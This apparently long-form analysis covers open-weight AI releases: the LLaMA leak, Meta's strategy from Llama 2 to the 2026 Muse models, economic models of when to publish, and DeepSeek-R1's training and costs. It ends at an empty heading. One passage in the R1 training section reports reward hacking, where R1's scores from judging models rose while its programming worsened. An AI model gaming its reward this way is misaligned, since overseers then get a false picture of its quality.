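The models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When asked a technical question about machine learning, one model gave an overview, a list and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but got the content completely wrong. Raters without the relevant expertise could easily miss such errors. The researchers had left out programming prompts because the raters couldn't judge them reliably.

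Imitation did work for narrow tasks. After training on 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of one factual test, the models came close to ChatGPT on that test. To improve across the board, they needed a better base model, which still meant paying for those million chip-hours or more. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should put their effort into building better base models.

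### The Google memo

On 4 May the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google document whose author argued nearly the reverse. The author warned that while Google and OpenAI competed with each other, "a third faction has been quietly eating our lunch", meaning open source. The author thought neither company had a moat, an advantage that protects a business from competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, said that they had verified the document, that it gave the opinion of one unnamed Google researcher, and that they disagreed with it.

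The memo's argument starts from the leak, which gave outsiders their first really capable base model. LoRA then let almost anyone improve it for about $100 in less than a day. The improvements can be combined, so one person can add instruction-following, another dialogue and another tool use. A company that retrains a giant model from scratch loses these additions, so the author expected many people making small changes to outpace it. The author also thought customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was comparable, and wanted Google to take small models more seriously, learn from outside work and publish some of its own weights. The author called Meta the "one clear winner" because so many people were working on its architecture for free.

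The weak step in the memo's argument is the claim that cheap fine-tuning can make up for a smaller base model. Its author called the Vicuna team's method suspect, but still wrote that the best of these models were largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues cited the memo as an example of that belief, and their results are strong evidence against it.

The memo is less useful as evidence about the race than its fame suggests. One insider thought that competition was tightening and that free models were about to take Google's customers. But the same insider blamed giant models for slowing Google down, and a company that took the advice would have put less effort into pushing the frontier. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disagreed with the memo in an interview with The Verge, which TechYes reposted.

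Google was in a hurry that spring. The interviewer described its merger of two research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, as a way to get products to market faster. But OpenAI had launched ChatGPT the previous November, and Microsoft was already putting OpenAI's models into its products, which was reason enough for the merger even without the leak. OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March, too soon for the leak to have affected its training. Google released the first of its open-weight Gemma models in February 2024, but by then Llama 2 was already out. None of these accounts links a change of schedule at Google or OpenAI to the leak. Such a change could have gone unreported, since companies seldom publish their internal plans, but there is little evidence that the leak affected the pace of development.

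Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote of a "race to the bottom" that month. As quoted by CyberScoop, he meant a move from tight control of models towards spreading them as widely as possible, with Facebook using openness to stand out. This is different from a race to build stronger models.

### What the senators accused Meta of

Critics blamed Meta from the first week for handing the model out too freely, as The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023) reported. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley made the fullest complaint in a June letter, signed as chair and ranking member of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023). They objected to Meta's "seemingly minimal protections" and to its apparent failure to assess what would happen if the weights spread. They also objected that LLaMA would write a message from a fake son asking for money,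 which ChatGPT refused to do. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what criteria it had used, and what safeguards it had put in place.

Some of this criticism was unfair. The senators wrote that the LLaMA paper did not seem to have considered the ethics of release, but Touvron and colleagues had tested the models for bias, toxic language and false statements. The senators did have a point, because the paper did not discuss what would happen if an approved user passed the files on.

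The senators also conflated two accusations. By saying that Meta "should have known", they accused it of negligence. But they also put the word "leak" in quotation marks and remarked that Meta's chief AI scientist had described open models as key to the company's commercial success, hinting at something worse, that Meta had wanted the weights to spread.

### Negligence and intention

An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its aim or a means to its aim. It is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable agent in its position would, even if it hopes that nothing goes wrong. The leaker uploaded the files to distribute them and so intended the distribution, whatever the motive. Presser, who put up a new copy after Meta had closed the link, also intended it.

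The evidence suggests that Meta did not plan the leak but found that it could tolerate it. Meta chose a non-commercial licence, cut off the stolen link within hours and pursued hundreds of repositories. It may also have benefited from the leak, as the Google researcher thought, but that would not show intent.

The case for negligence depends as much on how many people received the model as on how trustworthy they were. Each approved applicant received the whole model, so any one of them could leak it. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the files, the chance that at least one does is 63% with 100 recipients and more than 99% with 500. Vetting reduces the risk from each person, but approving many people can cancel out that benefit. The link also worked for a stranger who found it. A stricter link would only have slowed the spread, though, because the leaker already had the files.

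Meta could have kept the weights on its own servers and let researchers work on them there, as the senators suggested. But some research requires full access, and Meta wanted people without large budgets to be able to do it. One could defend Meta as having accepted a known risk for a decent purpose, but only if it weighed the risk, and it has shown little sign of having done so.

Even if Meta was negligent, stricter controls would have done much less to limit racing than to prevent misuse, which was the senators' concern. Meta was willing to give the model to industrial laboratories around the world and had published its training recipe in the paper. Touvron and colleagues also hoped that releasing the models to researchers would "accelerate the development of large language models". If faster development is the harm, Meta openly invited some of it before the leak.

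### Two variations on the case

Suppose Meta had kept the weights on well-guarded servers, and skilled attackers had broken in and posted them on 3 March. The public would have had the same files on the same day, and any effect on competition would have been the same. Yet most people would blame Meta far less, or not at all. Since the consequences are identical, Meta's share of the blame in the real case depends on how it guarded the weights. Strict controls excuse a company only if they are adequate against the thieves it can expect, and the March 2023 leaker needed no skill beyond making a torrent.

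If nobody had leaked LLaMA and Meta had still released Llama 2 on 18 July, the public would have waited 137 days longer for good weights from Meta. Alpaca would probably have appeared when it did, while hobbyists' projects such as llama.cpp might have started in the summer. On this assumption, the leak brought much of the tinkering forward by at most four and a half months.

Meta intended everyone to have the Llama 2 weights it released in July, so neither a leaker nor negligence can be blamed for their spread. It also let companies use them commercially, which made Llama 2 more useful to most competitors than a leaked model they had no right to sell. A critic who cares about racing should therefore worry more about the July release than the March leak, and has to criticize Meta's reasons for releasing the model instead of its security.

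The second variation assumes that Meta would have released Llama 2 without the leak. Meta might have been less willing to do so if it had not seen what outsiders did with LLaMA in the spring. In that case the leaker also contributed to the later releases, but only through a decision that Meta was free to make differently.

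## Why Meta gave its models away, and what changed in 2026

After the LLaMA leak, Meta still published the weights of Llama 2 and its successors for almost two years, while the cost of training them rose steeply. Mark Zuckerberg told developers and shareholders that releasing them served the company's interests. In April 2026 Meta launched a model whose weights it kept private, and by October it was publishing large models again, though not its newest one.

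### From Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens and released it in three sizes, the largest with 70 billion weights. Meta also published chat versions, fine-tuned using people's ratings of the models' answers, so a downloader no longer had to repeat the Alpaca team's work to get a usable chatbot. In Meta's own comparison on MMLU, the test covering 57 subjects, the largest model scored 68.9%. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, scored 70.0%, and GPT-4, then four months old, scored 86.4%.

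A year later Meta came much closer. Its Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, scored 87.3% on MMLU against 89.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model was probably the high point of the Llama series.

Meta switched to a mixture-of-experts design with Llama 4 in April 2025. Such a model contains many sub-networks but uses only a few of them for each token, so it needs little computation for its size. Maverick, the larger of the two models Meta published, has 400 billion weights but uses only 17 billion per token. Meta also previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, but did not publish it.

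Maverick at first seemed near the frontier because it came second on LMArena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers. But Meta had submitted a version tuned for conversation, and the version that people could download came 32nd when the site tested it. Some critics also accused Meta of training on the test questions. An executive who has since left the company denied this at the time (Fortune, 2026).

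| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | July 2023 | July 2024 | April 2025 |
| Largest published model | 70 billion weights | 405 billion | 400 billion, 17 billion in use per token |
| Position when released | Near GPT-3.5, far below GPT-4 | Close to GPT-4o | Disputed, but behind the best closed models |
| Commercial use | Free, except for the largest companies | Same | Same, but no rights for developers based in the EU |
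| Training other models on its outputs | Forbidden | Allowed, if the new model's name starts with "Llama" | Same as Llama 3.1 |

Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released needed Meta's permission to use it. This clause in the licence applied to existing giants such as Google and Tencent, but a start-up could pass the limit later without losing its rights. Meta would have had little reason to include the clause if it had only wanted to spread AI as widely as possible.

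### What Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg made the business case in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Meta's apps reach most people through phones whose software Apple or Google controls, and Zuckerberg complained that Apple's fees and rules had stopped Meta from building things it wanted to. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way.

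That is a good reason for Meta to build its own model, but it could have done so without publishing the weights. Zuckerberg's case for publishing depended on the work others do around a popular model, such as writing software that runs it faster, designing chips for it and adapting it for customers. Meta could use what they made for Llama, but if they did this work for a closed competitor instead, Meta would have to pay for its own equivalents.

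Zuckerberg also argued in the letter that Meta could afford to give its models away because its business did not depend on selling access to them. Nearly all its revenue comes from advertising, and it needs language models for its products, much as it needs servers. He pointed to the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published its designs for servers and data centres. Suppliers adopted the designs as a standard, and he said this had saved Meta billions of dollars.

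A rough calculation shows why this could be a good bargain. Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, which would cost about $62 million at an assumed $2 an hour, excluding salaries and failed experiments. If a company spends $2 billion a year running its models, and outsiders find a way to run them 5% more cheaply, it saves $100 million in the first year. The hourly price, annual spending and 5% saving are hypothetical, but a company that uses AI on Meta's scale needs only small improvements from outsiders to recover the cost of a release.

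Zuckerberg gave shareholders similar reasons on earnings calls. In April 2023 he contrasted Meta with companies that sell cloud computing and therefore want to keep their software to themselves. In February 2024 he added that openness helped Meta recruit the best researchers, who like their work to be open. He also said that Meta's advantages lay in its data and products, which it was not giving away.

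The evidence on recruitment is mixed. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the LLaMA paper, left Meta in 2023 to help found Mistral, a French company that soon published competing models. Openness may have attracted people to Meta, but it didn't keep these two. Their departure also gave a competitor the experience of having trained such a model, which it couldn't have gotten from published weights.

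Besides claiming public benefits, Zuckerberg predicted that AI development would remain so competitive that publishing any one model would not give away a lasting advantage. If he was right, the releases did little to change the order of the leading companies, which would help Meta's defence. But his prediction was mainly about what Meta would lose, and it doesn't settle how much a developer further back would gain.

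### When it pays to publish

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) turns this kind of reasoning into a model of a race. Each developer has a level of progress and cares only about the gap between itself and its strongest rival. When it publishes an AI model, its own level rises because outsiders fix bugs and add features, and a better reputation helps it hire. Its rivals' levels also rise, by different amounts, as they learn from the model or build on it. A developer publishes if its own gain is larger than the increase in the level of its strongest rival, which may be a different company after the release than before.

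Suppose the leader's level is 10, a second developer's is 7 and a follower's is 6. The second developer is considering a release that would raise its own level by 1, the leader's by 0.5 and the follower's by 3.

| | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 10.5 |
| Releaser | 7 | 8 |
| Follower | 6 | 9 |
| Releaser's deficit to the leader | 3 | 2.5 |
| Leader's lead over the next developer | 3 | 1.5 |

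The release helps the releaser because its deficit falls from 3 to 2.5. The follower overtakes it, but in this model a developer doesn't care whether it is second or third. The release would stop helping only if the follower gained more than 5, because the follower would then be above 11 and the releaser more than 3 behind, a larger deficit than it started with.

Meanwhile the leader's lead has halved. In the 2013 race model with public information, a leader already taking less than full precautions would respond by halving its precautions. The releaser doesn't account for this added risk, so a company can make a race more dangerous by protecting its own position, even if it doesn't want anyone to hurry.

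The leader has much less reason to publish. If a release raised the leader's level by 1 and that of the developer at 7 by 3, the lead would shrink from 3 to 1. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that when everyone's models are closed, a developer that is well behind is more likely to be the first to open its models, because the leaders gain little from its work while outsiders still help it. That matches Meta's position in 2023, when it was behind OpenAI and Google.

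In a second version of the model, developers can open their work partly, for instance by publishing weights without training data, and the gains are proportional to how much they open. Suppose a full release would add 8.5 to the follower, with the other numbers unchanged. The second developer does best by going halfway, where it reaches 7.5 and the leader and follower both reach 10.25. If it opened any further, the follower would become its strongest rival and move further ahead of it. Meta's clause for giant companies can be read as a similar attempt, since Meta kept the general release while limiting what some strong rivals could do with it.

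The model assumes that developers know all these gains in advance, which no company does. It also leaves out revenue, and therefore the reason Meta gave most weight to. Mladenovic and colleagues judge whether a choice is good for society by the total progress of all developers. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would count that progress as a harm.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) analyzes a market with a developer that charges for its AI model, a company that builds an application on it, and a competitor that arrives later. Openness makes the application cheaper to build, but some of what the developer publishes also makes it easier for the company to switch to the competitor. Experience with the first model discourages switching, because the company would have to learn a new one. When experience matters little, the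 developer can't keep its customer for long, so it opens fully and charges a high fee while it can. When experience matters more, the customer is worth keeping but could still leave, so this is when the developer restricts openness most, to make leaving harder. When experience matters a great deal, the developer can open up again, though not fully, and cut its fee to encourage use. This analysis fits Llama poorly, because Meta charged most users nothing, but it may fit Meta now that it has begun selling access.

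A simpler explanation is that companies close their models once the models are good enough to sell. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, compare a developer's income from a closed model with the reputation it earns from an open one. A developer with a weak model gains by opening it, because it needs other companies to improve it. As the model gets better, customers will pay for it as it is, and the developer prefers to close it. This result depends partly on the assumption that better models cost more to open, in part because their safety risks must be managed. The assumption is reasonable, but a developer that ignored those risks would have less reason to close its models than the result suggests.

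### Who built on Llama

Developers had downloaded Llama models more than 350 million times by late 2024. The number of users was smaller, because one team may download the same file many times, but it was clearly large. Most were adapting a model to their own purposes. Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology, for instance, fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on Chinese medical knowledge to make HuaTuo, and another Chinese project used 110,000 instructions about traditional medicine. Projects like these may be useful, but they don't add a competitor at the frontier.

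In the best-known case, Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army, had built a military tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions, and planned to use it later for strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. Researchers at a state aircraft manufacturer with links to the army used Llama 2 in work on electronic warfare.

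Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission. It also called a single outdated model irrelevant to a competition in which China was investing enormous sums. The terms failed, since nobody could enforce them against a Chinese army laboratory. But Meta had a point about capability. Reuters could not establish that anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and its 100,000 training records were tiny compared with the trillion or more tokens used to train the underlying model. The episode is much better evidence that Meta had lost control of its models than that it had given China a lasting advantage.

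The Chinese companies that train their own large models matter more to the race, and they borrowed Llama's design rather than its weights. In November 2023 the start-up 01.AI acknowledged that its model Yi-34B used Llama's architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that the weights go into. It had trained the weights itself. That month DeepSeek released its first general language model, which had 67 billion weights, and said it had largely followed LLaMA's design. DeepSeek trained the model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens and reported that the model beat the largest Llama 2, then about four months old, particularly in mathematics and programming.

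Copying an architecture saves a developer many experiments, because someone else has already shown that the parts work together at a large scale. But LLaMA's parts were already public. Touvron and colleagues credited its three main changes to the standard design to earlier published models, including GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. A Chinese team without LLaMA could have assembled something similar from the same papers, after some failed experiments. Meta probably saved such teams months of work, and the weights themselves brought further savings only to teams that built on them.

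By 2024 DeepSeek did not need Meta's weights to compete. It built DeepSeek-V3 with a mixture-of-experts design and its own method of reducing the memory a model needs while generating text. It trained V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours, roughly an eleventh of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B, and reported better results than Meta's model on most tests. Meta adopted a mixture-of-experts design only with Llama 4, a little over three months after V3.

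DeepSeek did use Llama weights in January 2025, when it published six smaller models alongside R1. It made them by fine-tuning two Llama models and four from Alibaba's Qwen family on about 800,000 worked examples, most of them produced by R1. DeepSeek had built R1 on its own V3 model before using R1's answers to teach Llama to reason, so the smaller models don't prove that R1 depended on Meta, though people sometimes cite them as proof. DeepSeek could also have left Llama out, since a Qwen-based model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, while the Llama-based one with 70 billion scored 70.0%.

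This suggests that Llama helped Chinese universities and new companies get started in 2023, but helped the strongest Chinese developers much less after that. The early months may well have mattered most, because engineers could later use what they learned on Llama to build their own models. But such learning is hard to trace, and Llama was not the only model they could learn from.

Chinese models have since replaced Llama as the ones developers usually build on. By September 2025, about 63% of new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, according to researchers at Stanford. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen alone. One of Meta's main reasons for publishing its models had been to get help from outside developers, but by then those developers were working largely on other companies' models.

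### The closed Muse Spark

Zuckerberg had begun to qualify his support for open weights by the summer of 2025. On 30 July, he wrote in a letter about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. On an earnings call the same day, he said that some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether publishing them would mainly help competitors. In December, press reports about a planned closed model mentioned concern inside Meta that DeepSeek had copied parts of Llama's architecture.

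On 8 April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, a reasoning model, without releasing its weights. People could use it in Meta's apps, and selected partners could try it through an API. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made it more closed than competitors' paid models, which any developer could buy access to. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called the launch a pivot from the company's earlier strategy and reported that Meta's shares rose 6%.

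Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) gives no reason for keeping the weights closed. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, and Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models. The announcement describes a rebuilt training process that matched Llama 4 Maverick's capability with less than a tenth of the computation. Having just found such a method, Meta may have wanted to keep rivals from studying the resulting model, though the weights alone would not have shown them how to reproduce the method.

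The launch doesn't fit well with the prediction that trailing developers open up, because Meta was behind when it closed its model. It admitted weaknesses in programming and in long autonomous tasks, and Llama had met with a middling reception, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Mladenovic and colleagues' condition could still hold if Meta expected less help from outsiders than before, or if it feared that a fast follower such as DeepSeek would become its strongest rival. But the condition can fit a decision to open or to close a model, so it explains little until someone measures the gains.

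Meta's business had also changed. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that selling access to models was not Meta's business. By August 2026 he was planning a free service and an auction for people who wanted more computing power, as *The Future is for Everyone* explains. Once Meta sells access, a free copy of the same model can take its customers, which weakens its most distinctive reason for publishing. The recruitment argument for openness had weakened too. Meta spent heavily to staff the laboratory that built Muse Spark, which suggests that it was relying on pay at least as much as on openness.

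### Open weights again

Meta began publishing weights again on 10 August 2026, four months after the closed launch, starting with Muse Glimmer, a small, 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026). That licence does not restrict large companies, so Glimmer's terms were more generous than those of any Llama model.

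Zuckerberg's public case had also changed. He had earlier talked about Apple and the cost of servers, but now he talked about competition with China and the danger of a few companies or governments controlling superintelligence. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he wanted the United States to change its policies so that American companies could lead in open models, where Chinese companies were ahead. He also defended distillation, just as the Trump administration was promising to stop Chinese companies from using it on American models. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) quotes him as wanting to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Companies that are behind benefit more from that principle than the leaders do.

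In the same announcement, Zuckerberg said that developers would get access to a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2. Before that happened, Meta released version 1.3 on 2 September and would not say whether it would ever open the weights. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that European law gave Meta little incentive to do so, because its exemption for open-source models does not cover frontier models.

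On 15 October Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms is Muse Spark 1.2 under another name. It has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion at a time, and it fits in the combined memory of two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. Many developers can use it free, but the licence limits commercial use, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By early December Meta's description was out of date, because Amazon's Ergo had become the best American open-weight model on Raschka's index.

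Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has said that Meta will not open its strongest models but will keep publishing good ones, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型*, 2026). Google had followed much the same policy since 2024, releasing open Gemma models while keeping its Gemini models closed. With Llama 3.1, anyone could download the best model Meta had released. Under Meta's new policy, a competitor that downloads its weights gets a model that Meta has already improved on. In October 2026, the downloadable model was one version behind, and Meta had been offering its successor for six weeks.

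## DeepSeek-R1 and the companies that reacted to it

DeepSeek was small compared with Meta. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund called High-Flyer, founded it in 2023. It released several open-weight models that drew little notice outside the field before R1 came out on 20 January 2025. A week later, the chip company Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in a single day as investors sold its shares, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

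These reactions are the best-known evidence that an open release intensified the race. But companies may also have been reacting to R1's low cost, its Chinese origin and the free app it powered, and DeepSeek could have launched the same model without publishing the weights. As a releaser, DeepSeek can be blamed only for the effects that depended on publishing them.

### What came out on 20 January

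DeepSeek published R1's weights and code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. These terms were looser than Llama's and set no limit for large companies. DeepSeek (2025) also invited developers to "Distill & commercialize freely!" and let them train other models on answers from its paid API.

Few people could run the full model. At one byte per weight, its 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes, more than the memory of a standard server with eight H100 chips. The six smaller models DeepSeek published alongside it were much easier to run, and the smallest fits on a laptop.

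DeepSeek published a paper explaining how it had trained R1. In its press release, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, the company described this as sharing all its training techniques. It did not publish the training data, so R1 was not open source in the strict sense.

Most people who tried R1 never touched the weights. They used DeepSeek's website or its free phone app, which showed the model's reasoning before each answer. By 25 January people had downloaded the app 1.6 million times, and it was first in the iPhone charts in six countries, including the United States and China, according to Rai and Purnell (2025), in *What is China's DeepSeek and why is it freaking out the AI world?*

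### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from the base version of V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. DeepSeek had trained it to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese and English, but had not yet taught it to behave like a chatbot.

The next step was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a first experiment, R1-Zero. They gave the model questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result and programming tasks with automatic tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* also explains, and the model earned a separate reward for putting its reasoning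 and answer in the required format.

The training procedure then scores each of the 16 answers by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the answers are correct and all 16 have the right format. The average reward for correctness is 0.25, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so the questions have to be ones it answers correctly only some of the time.

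This method is called group relative policy optimization. A common alternative trains a second network, often about as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer will turn out. Comparing answers within a group makes that network unnecessary and saves much of the memory and computation.

Nobody showed R1-Zero how to solve a problem during this stage. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and switch approaches. The word "wait" hardly appeared in its reasoning early on but became common after about step 8,000.

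The model's reasoning built on what its base model, V3, had learned from its training text. Guo and colleagues point out that this text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. Some of the web pages in it also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen good approaches that V3 already produced some of the time.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English in the middle of a solution. To make a usable product, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

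1. It fine-tuned the V3 base on thousands of readable worked solutions. Many began as R1-Zero's answers, which V3 and human annotators cleaned up.
2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language.
3. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 correct worked solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the V3 base on all of them.
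4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

In the last stage of training, DeepSeek needed other AI models to judge how helpful R1's answers were, because no simple program can mark an essay. It used those judgments only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. When R1 was trained on them for longer, its scores from the judging models rose while its programming got worse, a problem known as reward hacking.

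The smaller models needed no reinforcement learning at all, only fine-tuning on the examples from the third stage.

### How close R1 came to o1

The table compares R1 with V3 and with the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, using the scores that Guo and colleagues report.

| Test | V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1134 | 2061 | 2029 |
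| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 49.6% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

R1 matched o1 in mathematics and contest programming, where its training had included many questions with checkable answers. It answered far fewer factual questions correctly than o1 and was worse at editing code. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so small differences in scores, such as the gap of less than one question on AIME, mean little.

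Ordinary users also rated R1 highly. On 24 January it tied for first with o1 and an experimental Google model on Chatbot Arena, the voting site later renamed LMArena, after the site adjusted for the style of the answers.

By then OpenAI had shown its next reasoning model, o3, so DeepSeek had caught up with a model that OpenAI was about to replace. Gary Marcus, a scientist known for criticising claims about AI, argued in Fortune (2025) that R1 was no smarter than earlier models, only cheaper to train, and that others could easily copy its technique.

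### What the $6 million paid for

In January 2025, many people said that R1 had cost about $6 million to train. That figure came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers only V3, the model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, which gives $5.576 million. The report states that this total excludes earlier research and trial experiments.

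The $6 million figure also leaves out salaries, and it is based on the price of renting chips rather than buying them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, they would have cost about $61 million to buy, excluding the building and the power supply. A company that wanted to repeat DeepSeek's work from scratch would have needed far more than $6 million.

DeepSeek did not publish the cost of R1's own training until September 2025, alongside the peer-reviewed version of the paper in *Nature*. The training cost $294,000 on top of the cost of V3, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek spent about $202,000 of this on R1-Zero, $82,000 on R1 itself and $10,000 on making training examples. The total excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials of the method on a smaller model, which used other chips.

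The V3 figure is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from V3's published size and quantity of training text that training would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million reported. Its dollar estimate was lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumed cheaper computation. DeepSeek had built an efficient model, but one that still fit the usual relation between computation and results.

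The second figure may matter more for competition than the first. Adding reasoning to V3 cost about 5% as much as training V3. Since DeepSeek had published both V3's weights and the method, another company could in principle start from V3 and pay only to add reasoning. It would still need several hundred powerful chips for a couple of weeks and engineers who could make the method work.

### Would a closed R1 have had the same effect?

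Two of DeepSeek's earlier releases give some idea of what would have happened if it had launched R1 on the same day, with the same app and prices, but kept the weights private. In November 2024 it offered a preview called R1-Lite, which performed about as well as the o1 preview on several tests. People could send it up to 50 messages a day for free on the web and could read its reasoning, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Reasoning Revealed*.

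| | R1-Lite preview, November 2024 | V3, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Private | Public | Public |
| Paper on the training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Visible reasoning | Yes | Not a reasoning model | Yes |
| Free phone app | No | From early January | Yes |
| Reaction outside the field | Small | Small | Worldwide |

Markets did not fall when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, which had public weights, a detailed paper and the famous low training cost, or when it released the preview, which had visible reasoning. R1 combined these features in a better model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them. It does show that publishing the weights of a strong Chinese model was not enough to make markets fall.

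Another comparison supports the view that openness mattered. On the same day as R1, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model with scores close to o1's. Moonshot published a paper about the model but did not release its weights, and the model received far less attention than R1. But Moonshot also had no app at the top of the American charts, which might explain the difference equally well.

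Other companies could run R1 on their own machines only because DeepSeek published its weights. People had downloaded the model from Hugging Face 10.9 million times by September 2025. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"* (2026) reports that companies previously relying on closed models began to put R1 directly into their products. DeepSeek might have had more paying customers if it had kept the weights closed.

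DeepSeek could have published the paper without the weights, and this would probably have preserved much of R1's large influence on research. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told *Nature* that nearly all work in 2025 on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, said that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the work suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without training on OpenAI's answers. OpenAI had shown with o1 that a model could learn to reason well but had kept the details of its training secret, so DeepSeek's paper saved others from having to search for a method that worked.

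DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, according to VentureBeat. Input prices also differed by a factor of about 27. DeepSeek could have charged just as little for a closed R1, at least at first. But because the weights were public, other companies could also offer R1, so customers did not have to worry that DeepSeek would raise the price once they depended on it.

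The preview showed that a company could display a model's reasoning without releasing its weights. Visible reasoning also helped competitors, because a model can learn more from a full solution than from a bare answer. DeepSeek trained its small models on 800,000 examples that averaged about 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. Buying that much text from R1 at its launch price would have cost about $9,400, though a buyer would also have had to pay for some wrong answers. Competitors could not buy the same text from o1, because OpenAI showed users only a summary of its reasoning. A closed R1 that displayed its reasoning would therefore still have helped others build reasoning models.

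DeepSeek's free app ran on the company's servers, so nobody needed the weights to use it. DeepSeek could have offered the same app while keeping R1 closed, and the app could still have reached number one in the same week.

The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. A closed Chinese model of the same quality would have prompted the same comparison. R1's open weights made its Chinese origin less of an obstacle for users, because an American company could run the model in the United States without sending its data to China.

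A closed R1 would therefore still have had the same app and price, and people would still have been surprised that a Chinese company had come so close. But they could not have downloaded the weights or built on them. Its influence on research would have depended on whether DeepSeek still published the paper.

### The market fall of 27 January

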